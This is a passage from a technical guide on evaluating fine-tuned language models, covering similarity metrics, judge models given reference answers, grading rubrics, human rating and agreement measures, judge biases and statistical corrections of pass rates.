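The matcher's results against the large judges are less certain. The verdicts treated as correct came from another judge model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, which had also supplied the verdicts used to train the matcher. The matcher may therefore have learned some of Nemotron's tendencies, which would raise its score here. Human annotators agreed with Nemotron on 97.5% of 3,212 verdicts, so this cannot explain the matcher's large lead over the rules, but it could affect differences of one or two points. The matcher had also trained on examples from two of the four passage-based question sets. It scored 88.2% on each of the other two, while Gemma scored 90.0% and 92.5%.

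Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also tested BLEURT, an older trained measure of text similarity, counting a response as correct if it scored above 0.5. On one set of easy science questions, BLEURT's verdict was right for only 15.1% of responses. Exactly 15.1% of the responses were wrong, so BLEURT had evidently rejected nearly every response. Before using a similarity score to pass or fail answers, a developer has to find a suitable threshold using responses that people have already marked.

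#### When formatting looks like ability

The rules gave some good models low scores. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 32B fell about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models. Llama 3 70B left out the required ending in more than 60% of its mathematics responses. Even when a model included the ending, the rules could reject a correct answer. They marked one response wrong because it put the correct answer, 45, inside the code for drawing a box around a number.

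Formatting can be especially misleading when a developer compares a model's scores before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning often changes how answers look. A model may appear to have become better at mathematics because it learned to write "Final answer:", or worse because it learned to chat. Formatting errors may matter to the product, but the developer should count them separately from wrong answers.

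Requiring a stricter format can lower accuracy. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told models to write only the final answer, average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.6% to 43.1%, because the models could no longer work through the problem in writing first. It is better to let the model reason freely and require a fixed format only for the last line.

### When a computed score is enough

A computed score can be enough when the correct answer is short and has few possible forms, as with labels, names, dates and numbers. Exact match suits fixed labels better than ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit to wrong labels. If the wording can vary a little, a trained matcher is safer, and storing several acceptable references for each question helps. For longer responses, BLEU with several strong references of similar length can help rank models whose quality differs clearly, but it is not reliable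 enough to decide whether a particular response is acceptable.

In a mixed test set like Raschka's, a single average would combine items the measure handles well with items it doesn't. The developer can score the factual questions by program and set aside the requests to rewrite or explain something. The developer can also score shuffled responses and unchanged copies of the input to see how much credit a useless answer gets. Marking about 100 responses by hand will then show whether the program's scores agree with a person's judgement on this task.

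No ROUGE-L threshold grades all three of Raschka's answers correctly, because any cut-off that accepts the Austen answer also accepts the answer that names the wrong cloud. Requests with many good answers, and long responses in which one wrong word matters, need a grader that considers the question and recognises which differences from the reference are important.

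## Scoring by a judge model that sees the reference

A judge model can accept "a bullet" in place of "lightning" and still reject "cumulus" in place of "cumulonimbus", which the similarity measures could not do. The developer puts the instruction, the reference answer and the model's response into one prompt that asks for a grade. The judge's output is text, so a program has to turn it into a number. The wording of the prompt and the details of the program both affect the score.

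### From a response to an average

Raschka, in *Chapter 7*, of the book, uses the instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters as the judge, which is small enough to run on a laptop. The prompt contains the instruction in its Alpaca frame, the reference (which it calls the "correct output") and the response. It asks for a score from 0 to 100. The judge scored the three printed test answers as follows:

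| Model's answer | Score | Judge's reason for taking off marks |
|---|---|---|
| "... as fast as a bullet" | 85 | Some people might find the comparison less vivid than lightning |
| "... is a cumulus cloud" | 40 | The cloud is the wrong one |
| "... is Jane Austen" | 95 | The name alone would have been enough |

The judge scored both acceptable answers far above the wrong one, but its reasons were less convincing than its ranking. It gave the cloud answer some credit for connecting thunderstorms with clouds, although the question had already made that connection. It also called the Austen answer "my own response", perhaps because the Alpaca frame inside the prompt includes an instruction to write a response. Labeling each part of the prompt clearly makes such confusion less likely.

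To score all 110 responses, Raschka tells the judge to reply with only a whole number. A program converts each reply to an integer and averages the scores. The grading took 70 seconds, and the average was 50.32.

Raschka sets the judge's temperature to 0 and fixes its random seed, so the same prompt should get the same score each time. When Thomas repeated the evaluation on his own computer, he got an average of 48.95 in each of several runs. Raschka warns that scores can differ slightly between operating systems. A stable score isn't necessarily accurate, since a judge could score a wrong answer 40 every time.

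Raschka also scored the model trained with a different prompt template. It averaged 48.87, which is 1.45 points below the first model, but the gap between Raschka's run and Thomas's was almost as large. The scores therefore give no good reason to prefer either template.

The program also needs a rule for replies it cannot read. Raschka's code prints any reply that does not convert to an integer, such as "85/100", and leaves that response out of the average. This can bias the result if the judge tends to add comments to certain kinds of answer. Suppose 100 replies convert and average 50, while the other ten responses deserved 20 each. The program reports 50, but the correct average is 47.3. Taking the first number in the reply is no safer, because "On a scale from 0 to 100, I give this 85" would count as 0. It is better to ask the judge again and read any reply that still fails by hand. The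 developer should also report how many scores went into the average, as Raschka's code does. All 110 replies converted in both Raschka's run and Thomas's.

An average score of 50.32 is consistent with very different shares of correct answers. If the judge gave every correct answer 90 and every wrong one 40, about 21% of the answers would be correct. If it gave the wrong ones 0 instead, about 56% would be correct. A developer who needs to know how many answers are acceptable should ask the judge whether each one is acceptable.

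Raschka uses the average mainly to compare models. On the same test, the base version of Llama 3 8B scored 58.51 and the instruction-tuned version scored 82.65. The second score may be a little high because the same model was the judge, and judge models tend to give their own answers higher scores. This bias is unlikely to explain most of the 32-point lead over the fine-tuned GPT-2.

### Describing each grade

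Raschka's short prompt defines 100 as the best score but describes no other score, so the judge model has no criteria for choosing between a 70 and an 80. Ayoosh Kathuria, a reader of the book, suggested a longer prompt that describes each grade from 1 to 5. An answer with minor inaccuracies gets 3, one with significant inaccuracies gets 2, and an irrelevant or incorrect one gets 1. The prompt also includes an offer of 100 graphics processors to the judge for a correct rating. Raschka describes the results as more accurate and less noisy but gives no figures.

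This rubric would probably give the cloud answer a 1 or a 2, which is harsher than 40 out of 100. However, it has its own weakness. The lowest grade covers both incorrect and excessively wordy answers, so a false answer and a rambling but correct one could get the same grade.

Several phrases in Kathuria's prompt closely match the prompt of *Prometheus* (2023), a judge model that researchers made by fine-tuning Llama 2 on examples of grading. Its prompt has four parts:

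- the instruction
- the response
- a reference answer that deserves a 5
- a rubric for one criterion, with a description of each grade from 1 to 5

The reference supplies the facts and an example of a top answer, while the rubric sets out how many marks each fault loses. A judge model given only the reference can check that "cumulonimbus" is right but has no guide to how severely to mark "cumulus". Without the reference, it has to rely on its own knowledge to detect the factual errors that the rubric penalises. Because each rubric covers one criterion, a developer can grade correctness and brevity in separate runs. *Prometheus 2* (2024) extended the design to choosing the better of two responses.

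Both rubric prompts also ask for written feedback before the grade, so the judge's reasoning can influence the grade. In Raschka's first examples, the judge explained the score only after giving it.

### Scoring several models together

In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 30*, Thomas explains that he stopped comparing models by running the judge on each one's responses separately and comparing the average scores. He worried that the judge might score one model's responses more leniently than another's. His judge, GPT-5.1 with default settings, was inconsistent even on a single wrong answer. When one model said that Sarah Palin wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-5.1 usually gave the answer 0, but sometimes gave it a few points because Palin is at least a real person. Another model named the novel as its own author and always got 0.

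To address this, he first saved all the models' responses. Then, for each instruction, he put the reference and every model's response into a single prompt and asked the judge to score each response. The program shuffled the order of the models every time, in case the judge favoured the first or last response. The judge returned the scores in a structured format that a program can read, with optional comments.

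Random variation between separate queries probably matters less than Thomas feared, because much of it cancels out over 110 responses. If each score varied independently by about 10 points, the average would vary by only about 1 point. Joint scoring also lets the judge apply the same standard to answers it sees side by side.

The rankings changed with joint scoring. OpenAI's GPT-2 small was 5.9 points ahead of the best model that Thomas had trained in the cloud when he used separate queries, but only 0.2 points ahead with joint scoring. Thomas had also fine-tuned all the models again before the second comparison, which can move a score by several points, so the new scoring method may not explain the whole change. When he repeated the joint scoring, the same models always came out in the stronger group, though some of them swapped places.

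A joint score also depends on the other responses in the prompt. GPT-2 small scored 16.66 in this comparison and 26.73 in Thomas's later comparison of 16 models, so scores from different batches should not be compared. A developer who trains another candidate has to score the whole group again. It also helps to include responses from a model already in use, as a standard for the candidates to meet.

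### What the judge gains from a reference

A judge can grade without a reference, and for many user requests none exists. The early evidence for including one came from mathematics. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that, with the usual prompt, the judge wrongly graded 70% of the maths cases tested. The failure rate fell to 15% when the judge solved each problem before seeing the responses and its solution was included in the grading prompt as the reference.

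The judge could work out everything in that reference for itself, so the improvement suggests that it often had the ability to solve the problem but didn't use it when grading. The method fails when the judge's solution is wrong, which turned out to be common. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions, and found that 15 had either a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

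Krumdick and colleagues then measured how much a correct reference helps a judge model. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added the 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected references. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect, and the researchers left out the 14% without a clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges.

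The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of responses on which judge and experts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. The table shows kappa for three of the judges when they marked one response at a time.

| Judge | Did the judge answer the question correctly itself? | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
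|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, all three judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly. An expert's reference helped most on those questions. It also let the small Qwen model outperform GPT-4o without a reference. These judges are old, and a current model would answer more of the questions correctly, but it would have the same problem with harder ones, such as those about a company's own products.

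Judges' leniency may also explain part of the gap between the "yes" and "no" rows. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges without references and found that all of them were too lenient, overestimating the share of correct answers by an average of 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the judge. Questions that a judge cannot answer are often hard for other models too, so more of the responses to them are wrong, and a lenient judge makes more mistakes in marking them. The higher share of wrong responses cannot explain the gain from an expert's reference, because the judge marked the same responses with and without it.

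A developer can save time by having a strong model draft the references, provided that somebody who knows the subject checks them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues gave all five judges either an expert's reference or one that GPT-4o had written and people had checked. Kappa was 0.69 with the expert's references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's, and the margins of error overlap. With no reference, kappa was 0.46.

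### Telling the judge how to use the reference

Raschka's prompt labels the reference the "correct output", while Thomas's joint prompt labels it "an example correct output", which implies that other answers may also be right. Neither prompt has instructions for handling a response that differs from the reference.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an explanation helps. It measured how often a judge made the same choice as people in five datasets where people had chosen the better of two responses. Eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters served as judges, and GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the references. Every judge saw each pair in both orders.

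Adding a reference to two prompts from earlier research raised average agreement by only about 2 points, from 72.3% to 74.0% and from 72.5% to 74.8%. Shi and colleagues' own prompt reached 73.7% without a reference, and their version with a reference, RefEval, reached 79.1%. RefEval instructs the judge to check facts and numbers against the reference, study how the reference meets the request, and mark down content that goes beyond it.

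Weaker judges usually gained more. Llama 3 8B, the judge in Raschka's example, rose from 72.3% to 77.5%. Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model got slightly worse. Much of the benefit probably came from information in GPT-4o's references that the small judges lacked. When GPT-4o judged with its own references, agreement rose by less than 1 point.

Better references still helped GPT-4o a little. On a collection that other researchers had designed to mislead judges, its agreement with people was 85.4% without a reference, 86.8% with references it wrote itself, and 88.4% after people corrected the references.

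In most of these experiments, judges chose between two responses, but Shi and colleagues also had judges grade single responses from 1 to 5, which is closer to Raschka's procedure. They then checked whether the response that people preferred had the higher grade. With a reference, agreement with people's preferences rose from 67.8% to 73.6% for the 11 open judges and from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

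In the same experiments, asking the judges to explain their reasoning before choosing did not make them more accurate. With one of the earlier prompts, agreement was 71.2% when the judge explained first and 72.3% when it chose immediately. Explanations are still useful to a developer who wants to know why a score is low.

RefEval's instructions also favour brief responses without explanation unless the user requested one. A developer whose users are beginners may want explanations, and would need to change that instruction before using the scores.

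### When the judge ignores the reference

A reference can correct a judge's mistakes only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do. They took short factual questions from four collections and replaced the correct references with wrong ones. For example, where the correct answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, they replaced him with either another goalkeeper or a random person from the same collection. They then wrote one response that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement.

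The judges had to say whether each response was correct according to the reference in the prompt. If the reference named the wrong goalkeeper, a response with the same wrong name should count as correct. This is a simple matching task, and almost every judge did well with the original references.

Many judges did badly when given random replacements for the references. On a collection of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what guessing would achieve. Replacing the references with plausible wrong answers lowered accuracy less, from 99.1% to 77.1%. The judges' most common error was rejecting responses that matched the replacement reference.

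Lee and colleagues also replaced some references with wrong answers that the judge itself had given earlier, and accuracy hardly fell. The judges could evidently follow the instructions, but they tended to rely on their training when the reference contradicted it. This tendency was stronger when the replacement was a famous person, and stronger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. That is somewhat reassuring for a developer whose references contain recent information, because the judge is more likely to accept those.

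The researchers conclude that the weakness persists in larger models, but reasoning models did much better in their tests. Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3% on the science questions, while the version that reasons in writing before it answers fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any collection. A developer using a recent reasoning model as the judge probably faces a much smaller problem than the main finding suggests.

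Changing the prompt helped less than changing the judge. Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1 under random replacement. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, but helped when the replacements were plausible.

Few real test sets contain references as absurd as the random ones. Conflicts are more likely when the test concerns a fictional world or when a company uses a familiar word in an unusual sense. The developer can test for the problem by writing a few responses that agree with these references and seeing whether the judge accepts them.

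### When the reference is wrong or incomplete

A judge that follows every reference will repeat the reference's mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues had people edit correct references to end with a wrong answer but keep their style. With these references, average kappa across the five judges fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 without any reference. Judges rejected many correct responses for disagreeing with the reference. Kappa was 0.50 with references taken from other questions, so references with subtly wrong answers did much more harm than irrelevant ones.

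Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that judges often ignored wrong references. The kind of question may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues asked for short facts, many of which the judges knew well, while many of Krumdick and colleagues' questions needed several steps of calculation. A judge is more likely to overrule a reference about a well-known fact than to notice one changed step in an accounting problem. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges sometimes noticed the error and marked the response correctly, but a developer should not count on this.

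A correct reference can also leave the marking rule unclear. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) checked 100 decisions by each of three judges that had the correct answers to maths problems. Gemma 2 27B wrongly accepted answers at a rate of 15% and never wrongly rejected one. GPT-4o wrongly rejected answers at a rate of 10% and never wrongly accepted one. Every error involved units of measurement, which the judges treated differently. A sentence in the rubric about whether units matter might have prevented many of these errors.

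Partial credit causes similar trouble. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared recent judges with experts who had graded students' mathematics. Even the best judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, differed from the expert by at least two points on 26.3% of the answers, and GPT-5.2 did so on 41.1%. The researchers examined 64 cases of strong disagreement. The most common cause, in 26 of them, was the judge's view of how serious an error was. Judges often gave marks for reasoning that was missing from the answer. The 40 points for Raschka's cloud answer are an example of the same leniency, and a better judge model does not necessarily fix it. If a wrong fact makes an answer useless in the product, the rubric has to assign that answer the lowest grade.

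### Open-ended requests

When a request has many good answers, a reference may help the judge or make it accept too narrow a range of answers. Lyu, Wang and colleagues compared these effects across 11 kinds of task in *HREF* (2024). They collected 438 instructions with human-written answers, and paired responses from 32 models with responses from Llama 3.1 405B. Four people compared the responses in each of the 1,752 pairs without seeing the human-written answer. The researchers then measured how often a judge agreed with the majority of the four.

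The human-written answers raised GPT-4's agreement from 59.4% to 62.6% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 66.2% to 67.9%. The smallest Llama model became less accurate. Lyu and colleagues suspect that a judge needs a certain level of ability to make use of a reference. Behind Llama 3.1 70B's small overall gain were large differences between tasks:

| Task | Agreement without the reference | Agreement with the reference |
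|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| Reasoning over numerical data | 66.8% | 73.8% |
| Writing something new, such as a poem | 64.1% | 70.3% |
| Rewriting | 73.4% | 75.4% |
| Summarising | 68.0% | 66.9% |
| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| General questions without a supplied text | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Fact checking | 69.0% | 64.0% |

The reference helped most where an answer could be checked against a text or table, and it reduced agreement on brainstorming. But it also raised agreement on creative writing and lowered it on fact checking, so the difference is not simply between closed and open tasks. Each task has only about 160 pairs on average, and the results vary between judges. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, gained nothing from references on creative writing. The table therefore doesn't reliably show which kinds of request need a reference, but it does give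 a reason to test each kind separately.

Lyu and colleagues also tried using loss to choose between responses. For each pair, they chose the response from the model that gave the human-written answer the lower perplexity. This agreed with people 50.3% of the time, compared with 48.2% for choosing at random. As in the earlier comparisons across model families, loss was a poor guide to answer quality.

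A developer who uses human-written answers should give them to the judge as background information, not as a competing response. When the researchers asked judges to compare a model's response directly with the human-written answer, every judge strongly preferred the model's response. As background, the same human-written answers were more useful than references written by GPT-4 Turbo.

When many answers are acceptable, a judge can use several references, but Shi and colleagues found that the results depend on how they are combined. Running the judge separately with each reference and taking a majority vote raised RefEval's agreement from 78.2% to 78.9% on four of the collections. Putting three references into a single prompt gave at most 76.2%, worse than using one.

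On balance, the evidence favours showing the judge a reference whenever the response makes checkable claims, including factual claims in a longer answer. The case is weaker for similes, slogans and lists of ideas. For these, a rubric can state the requirements, and the prompt can describe the reference as one acceptable example. For Raschka's simile, the rubric would ask for a comparison that conveys great speed. "Bullet" and "cheetah" would then get full marks, because the judge would have no reason to deduct points for an answer less vivid than "lightning".

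If the developer is unsure which method suits a task, it takes little effort to score the same responses with and without the reference and read those whose scores differ most. A response that scores well only without the reference may contain an error the judge missed without it. It may also be a good answer that the reference's author did not think of, or a correct answer to a question whose reference is wrong.

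## Human ratings, judge errors and the uncertainty of an average

When a judge model scores a response differently with and without the reference, a person has to decide which score is right. Developers therefore use human ratings to measure how often a judge is wrong, as well as to evaluate a model directly. People make mistakes too, and even with perfect ratings, an average over 110 test items only estimates how the model will do on other requests.

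### Collecting human ratings

Raters can grade each response on a scale or choose the better of two. Choosing is often easier because the rater needs no fixed idea of what separates a 3 from a 4. But the better of two responses may still be too poor to release, so a release decision needs at least some grades against a fixed standard, such as "acceptable" or "not acceptable". Forced choices can make a result look more certain than it is when two responses are about equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) describes this problem in judge models. It can also occur with human raters, so the rating form should allow ties.

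Raters should judge responses without knowing which model wrote them, as voters on Chatbot Arena do. The developer should also shuffle the order of the responses.

Written instructions can settle many disputes in advance. For Raschka's test, they would have to cover whether a full sentence is acceptable when the reference is just a name, and whether "cumulus" earns any credit. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) based their judge prompts on the guidelines for their human raters, so that people and models applied the same rules.

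The choice of raters depends on what they have to notice. Members of the public can say whether an explanation is clear to them, but the crowd workers in Gudibande and colleagues' study often missed false statements in fluent answers. Checking specialised facts requires a rater who knows the subject.

Raters disagree because the instructions are vague, because they value different things, or because one of them lacks the relevant knowledge. They also make plain mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), four people answered each of 315 questions meant to be easy. Of the 1,260 answers, 248 were wrong, and a reviewer attributed 244 of these to the person rather than the question. One question was about an event that never happened, and three of the four people answered with the name of a real treaty. Raters can make the same kind of mistake, although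 the people in this study were answering questions rather than rating responses.

It therefore helps to have two or three people rate at least part of the sample independently. Thakur and colleagues had three people mark 1,200 short trivia answers. On average, each rater agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, so the researchers used one rater for the rest. Raters seldom agree this often on longer answers. The developer should also keep the disputed items, because removing them leaves only the cases that are easy to judge.

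### Agreement and kappa

The share of items on which two raters agree can be misleading when most answers are good. Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that they would reach by chance. Here are two invented sets of 100 answers:

| | Most answers acceptable | Half the answers acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters accept | 82 | 42 |
| Only one rater accepts | 16 | 16 |
| Both raters reject | 2 | 42 |
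| Agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

In the first set, each rater rejects ten answers, but they have only two rejections in common. Despite their 84% agreement, the raters have almost no shared view of what makes an answer bad.

Thakur and colleagues use a similar measure, Scott's pi. It calculates chance agreement from the two raters' average acceptance rate, so a judge gets a lower score for being consistently more lenient than people.

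### How closely judges match people

*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 language models as judges on four datasets in which people had chosen the better of two responses. The table shows results for the strongest judge overall (an August 2024 version of GPT-4o) and for Llama 3 8B, which Raschka uses. Choosing at random would score 50%.

| Collection | Agreement between people | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
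|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural (short instructions) | 90% | 97.5% | 70.5% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial (designed to mislead judges) | 95% | 84.5% | 43.6% |
| MT-Bench (conversations) | 81% | 79.8% | 72.5% |
| InstruSum (summaries to order) | 100% | 81.3% | 61.7% |

On the MT-Bench conversations, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. It did much worse than people on the misleading pairs, and Llama 3 8B did worse than random guessing. Human agreement on InstruSum is 100% only because the researchers kept just the pairs on which all the raters agreed.

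More elaborate prompts helped only in some cases. GPT-4o averaged 85.7% with a simple prompt and 81–83% with the prompts of three popular benchmarks. But across 25 open models, seven of the 15 ways of prompting tested were significantly more accurate on average than the simple prompt, and weaker judges tended to gain the most. In the best of the seven, the judge analyses each response separately before comparing the two. These figures don't carry over directly to Raschka's test, where the judge grades one response at a time and sees a reference answer.

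The experiment by Thakur and colleagues is closer to that situation. Their judges saw reference answers to 400 trivia questions and marked nine models' responses as correct or incorrect. Llama 3 8B agreed with people well over 80% of the time, but its Scott's pi was only 0.59. The three best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, reached 0.87–0.88, compared with 0.96 for people. Even judges with a pi above 0.80 scored some models up to 5 points higher or lower than people did.

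Thakur and colleagues also report that a judge that agrees with humans over 90% of the time can give a score more than 10 points from theirs. Both figures can't come from the same set of right-or-wrong verdicts, because a 10-point difference in score requires disagreement on at least 10% of the verdicts. The agreement figure is presumably an average over several models, while the 10-point difference is for a single model. Even a 5-point error is larger than most differences between good checkpoints.

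A judge can score responses inaccurately and still rank models correctly. A program that only searched each response for the reference answer had a pi of 0.64, but its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. The program was consistently too strict. The models also ranged from small base models to GPT-4 Turbo, which made them easier to rank than similar checkpoints.

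The kinds of error a judge misses matter as much as how often it misses them. Researchers classified the errors in 900 answers from a small Llama model. As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were incomplete, such as a list of Tudor monarchs without their numbers. Some weaker judges accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a trivia question.

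Newer judges with good reference answers appear to make fewer mistakes. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade 58,752 responses to simple questions. Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed the rejected answers and marked only about 3% of them as possibly correct. The audit did not cover accepted answers, so it does not show how often the judge accepted a wrong one.

### Four biases and their remedies

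*The Coin Flip Judge* found that GPT-4o-mini chose the response shown first 72% of the time. The reported p-value of 0.024 suggests a sample of only a few dozen comparisons, so the true figure could be much lower. If a developer always put the new model's response first, a bias of that size would give the new model a 72% win rate over an equally good one.

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and average the results, as Liu and colleagues did. This removes the advantage a response gets from its position, but if the judge picks the same position both times, the average doesn't show which response is better. A judge that picks the response shown first 72% of the time across both orders must give contradictory verdicts on at least 44% of the pairs. Grading responses separately avoids the problem, although Thakur and colleagues found that most of the smaller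 judges were sensitive to the order of the reference answers.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested whether judges favor longer answers by padding 23 answers with reworded copies of their own lists. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. The size of the bias therefore depends heavily on the judge, and a developer can repeat this test on their own judge in an afternoon.

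Training can make a judge harder to mislead. OffsetBias, a version of Llama 3 8B trained further to counter such biases, scored 79.9% on the misleading pairs in Liu and colleagues' tests, up from 43.6%. Without a better judge, the developer can compare win rates among pairs whose answers are similar in length. Removing every effect of length would go too far, though, because users often prefer longer answers too.

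The MT-Bench study also found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers considered the data too limited to establish a general bias. Using a judge from a different developer is a sensible precaution, especially if the first judge also wrote the training answers, but changing judges can change the result. *The Coin Flip Judge* found a kappa of only 0.51 for agreement between judges, and about one result in four depended on the choice of judge. Using a panel makes the result less dependent on any one judge.

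**Leniency.** Thakur and colleagues estimated that Llama 2 70B, used as a judge, applied the standard correctly 66% of the time and accepted 99% of answers the rest of the time. This implies that it accepted about 34% of wrong answers. The same calculation gives 12% for Llama 3 70B and 9% for GPT-4 Turbo.

Telling the judge to be strict lowers the scores. Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked GPT-OSS-120B to rate four models' explanations from 1 to 5, then added three lines of instructions to be harsh but fair. The average coherence score fell by about 0.4 to 0.5 for three of the models. For GPT-OSS's own explanations it fell from 4.86 to 3.63, the opposite of what favouring its own style would produce. Without human ratings, nobody can tell whether the harsher scores were more accurate. Measuring the judge's errors and correcting for them is more dependable.

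### Correcting a pass rate

The correction needs two figures. Sensitivity is the share of good responses that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad responses that it rejects. To estimate them, people label a sample of responses and the developer compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge's pass rate will on average be

$$p = \theta \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

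Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If a judge with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.70 accepts 80% of the responses, the corrected estimate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or 77%.

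The correction is small here because two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The judge wrongly accepts about 7% of all responses and wrongly rejects about 4%. With a weaker model, the same judge would be much further off:

| True pass rate | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 56% |
| 77% | 80% |
| 95% | 92% |

The judge overrates weak models and slightly underrates very good ones. It also shrinks every difference between models to 65% of its true size, since the formula's denominator is 0.65, so a real improvement of 10 points would appear as 6.5 points.

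#### How many human labels it takes

The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test sample and the human-labelled sample. In one of the paper's examples, an interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 human labels, even with an unlimited number of judged responses.

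If people are going to label responses anyway, the developer could use their pass rate without the judge. Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity adds precision only if both are above about 85%, and higher still when the true pass rate is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier collection.

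Another method starts from the human pass rate and uses the judge only to adjust it. Its general name is prediction-powered inference, and the version below is called PPI++:

$$\hat\theta = \text{human rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on all responses} - \text{judge's rate on the labelled ones})$$

Suppose people accept 78 of 100 labelled responses, and the judge accepts 81 of the same 100 but 80% of a much larger set. The labelled sample was probably slightly easier than average, so with a weight of λ = 0.65 the estimate falls to 78 + 0.65 × (80 − 81), or about 77%. The weight is smaller for a worse judge and close to zero for a useless one.

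For a judge with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.70, 100 human labels and 1,000 other judged responses, the approximate 95% margins are:

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±10 points |
| PPI++ | ±6 points |

None of this is worth doing for Raschka's 110 responses, because a person could label them all in a couple of hours, and the judge's ratings would then add no information.

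*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate to test whether a model's failure rate is below a fixed limit. This test is closer to a release decision than an estimate alone, because the developer has to show that the failure rate is below the limit despite the uncertainty in both samples.

#### When the correction makes things worse

Labels are expensive, so it helps to measure a judge's errors once and reuse the result for every new model. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula allows this even if the new model has a different pass rate, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models. They also show that the standard form of prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the pass rate differs.

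*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example of a judge whose reliability differed between two models. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was poor at telling Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones and almost useless at doing so for Gemma. Its sensitivity plus its specificity, minus 1, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, where 0 means no better than chance.

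| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Correcting with shared error rates made an already wrong estimate worse, and the resulting interval did not reveal the problem. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead, and its interval did not contain the true value. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equal and the judges performed better, the correction with shared error rates still showed a clear lead for Qwen.

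A fine-tuned model may well answer in a different style from its predecessor, which can change how a judge rates it. Fiedler recommends checking the judge's error rates separately for each model and reporting them with the corrected result. If the judge is little better than chance, the evaluation needs a better judge or more human labels.

### The margin of error of an average

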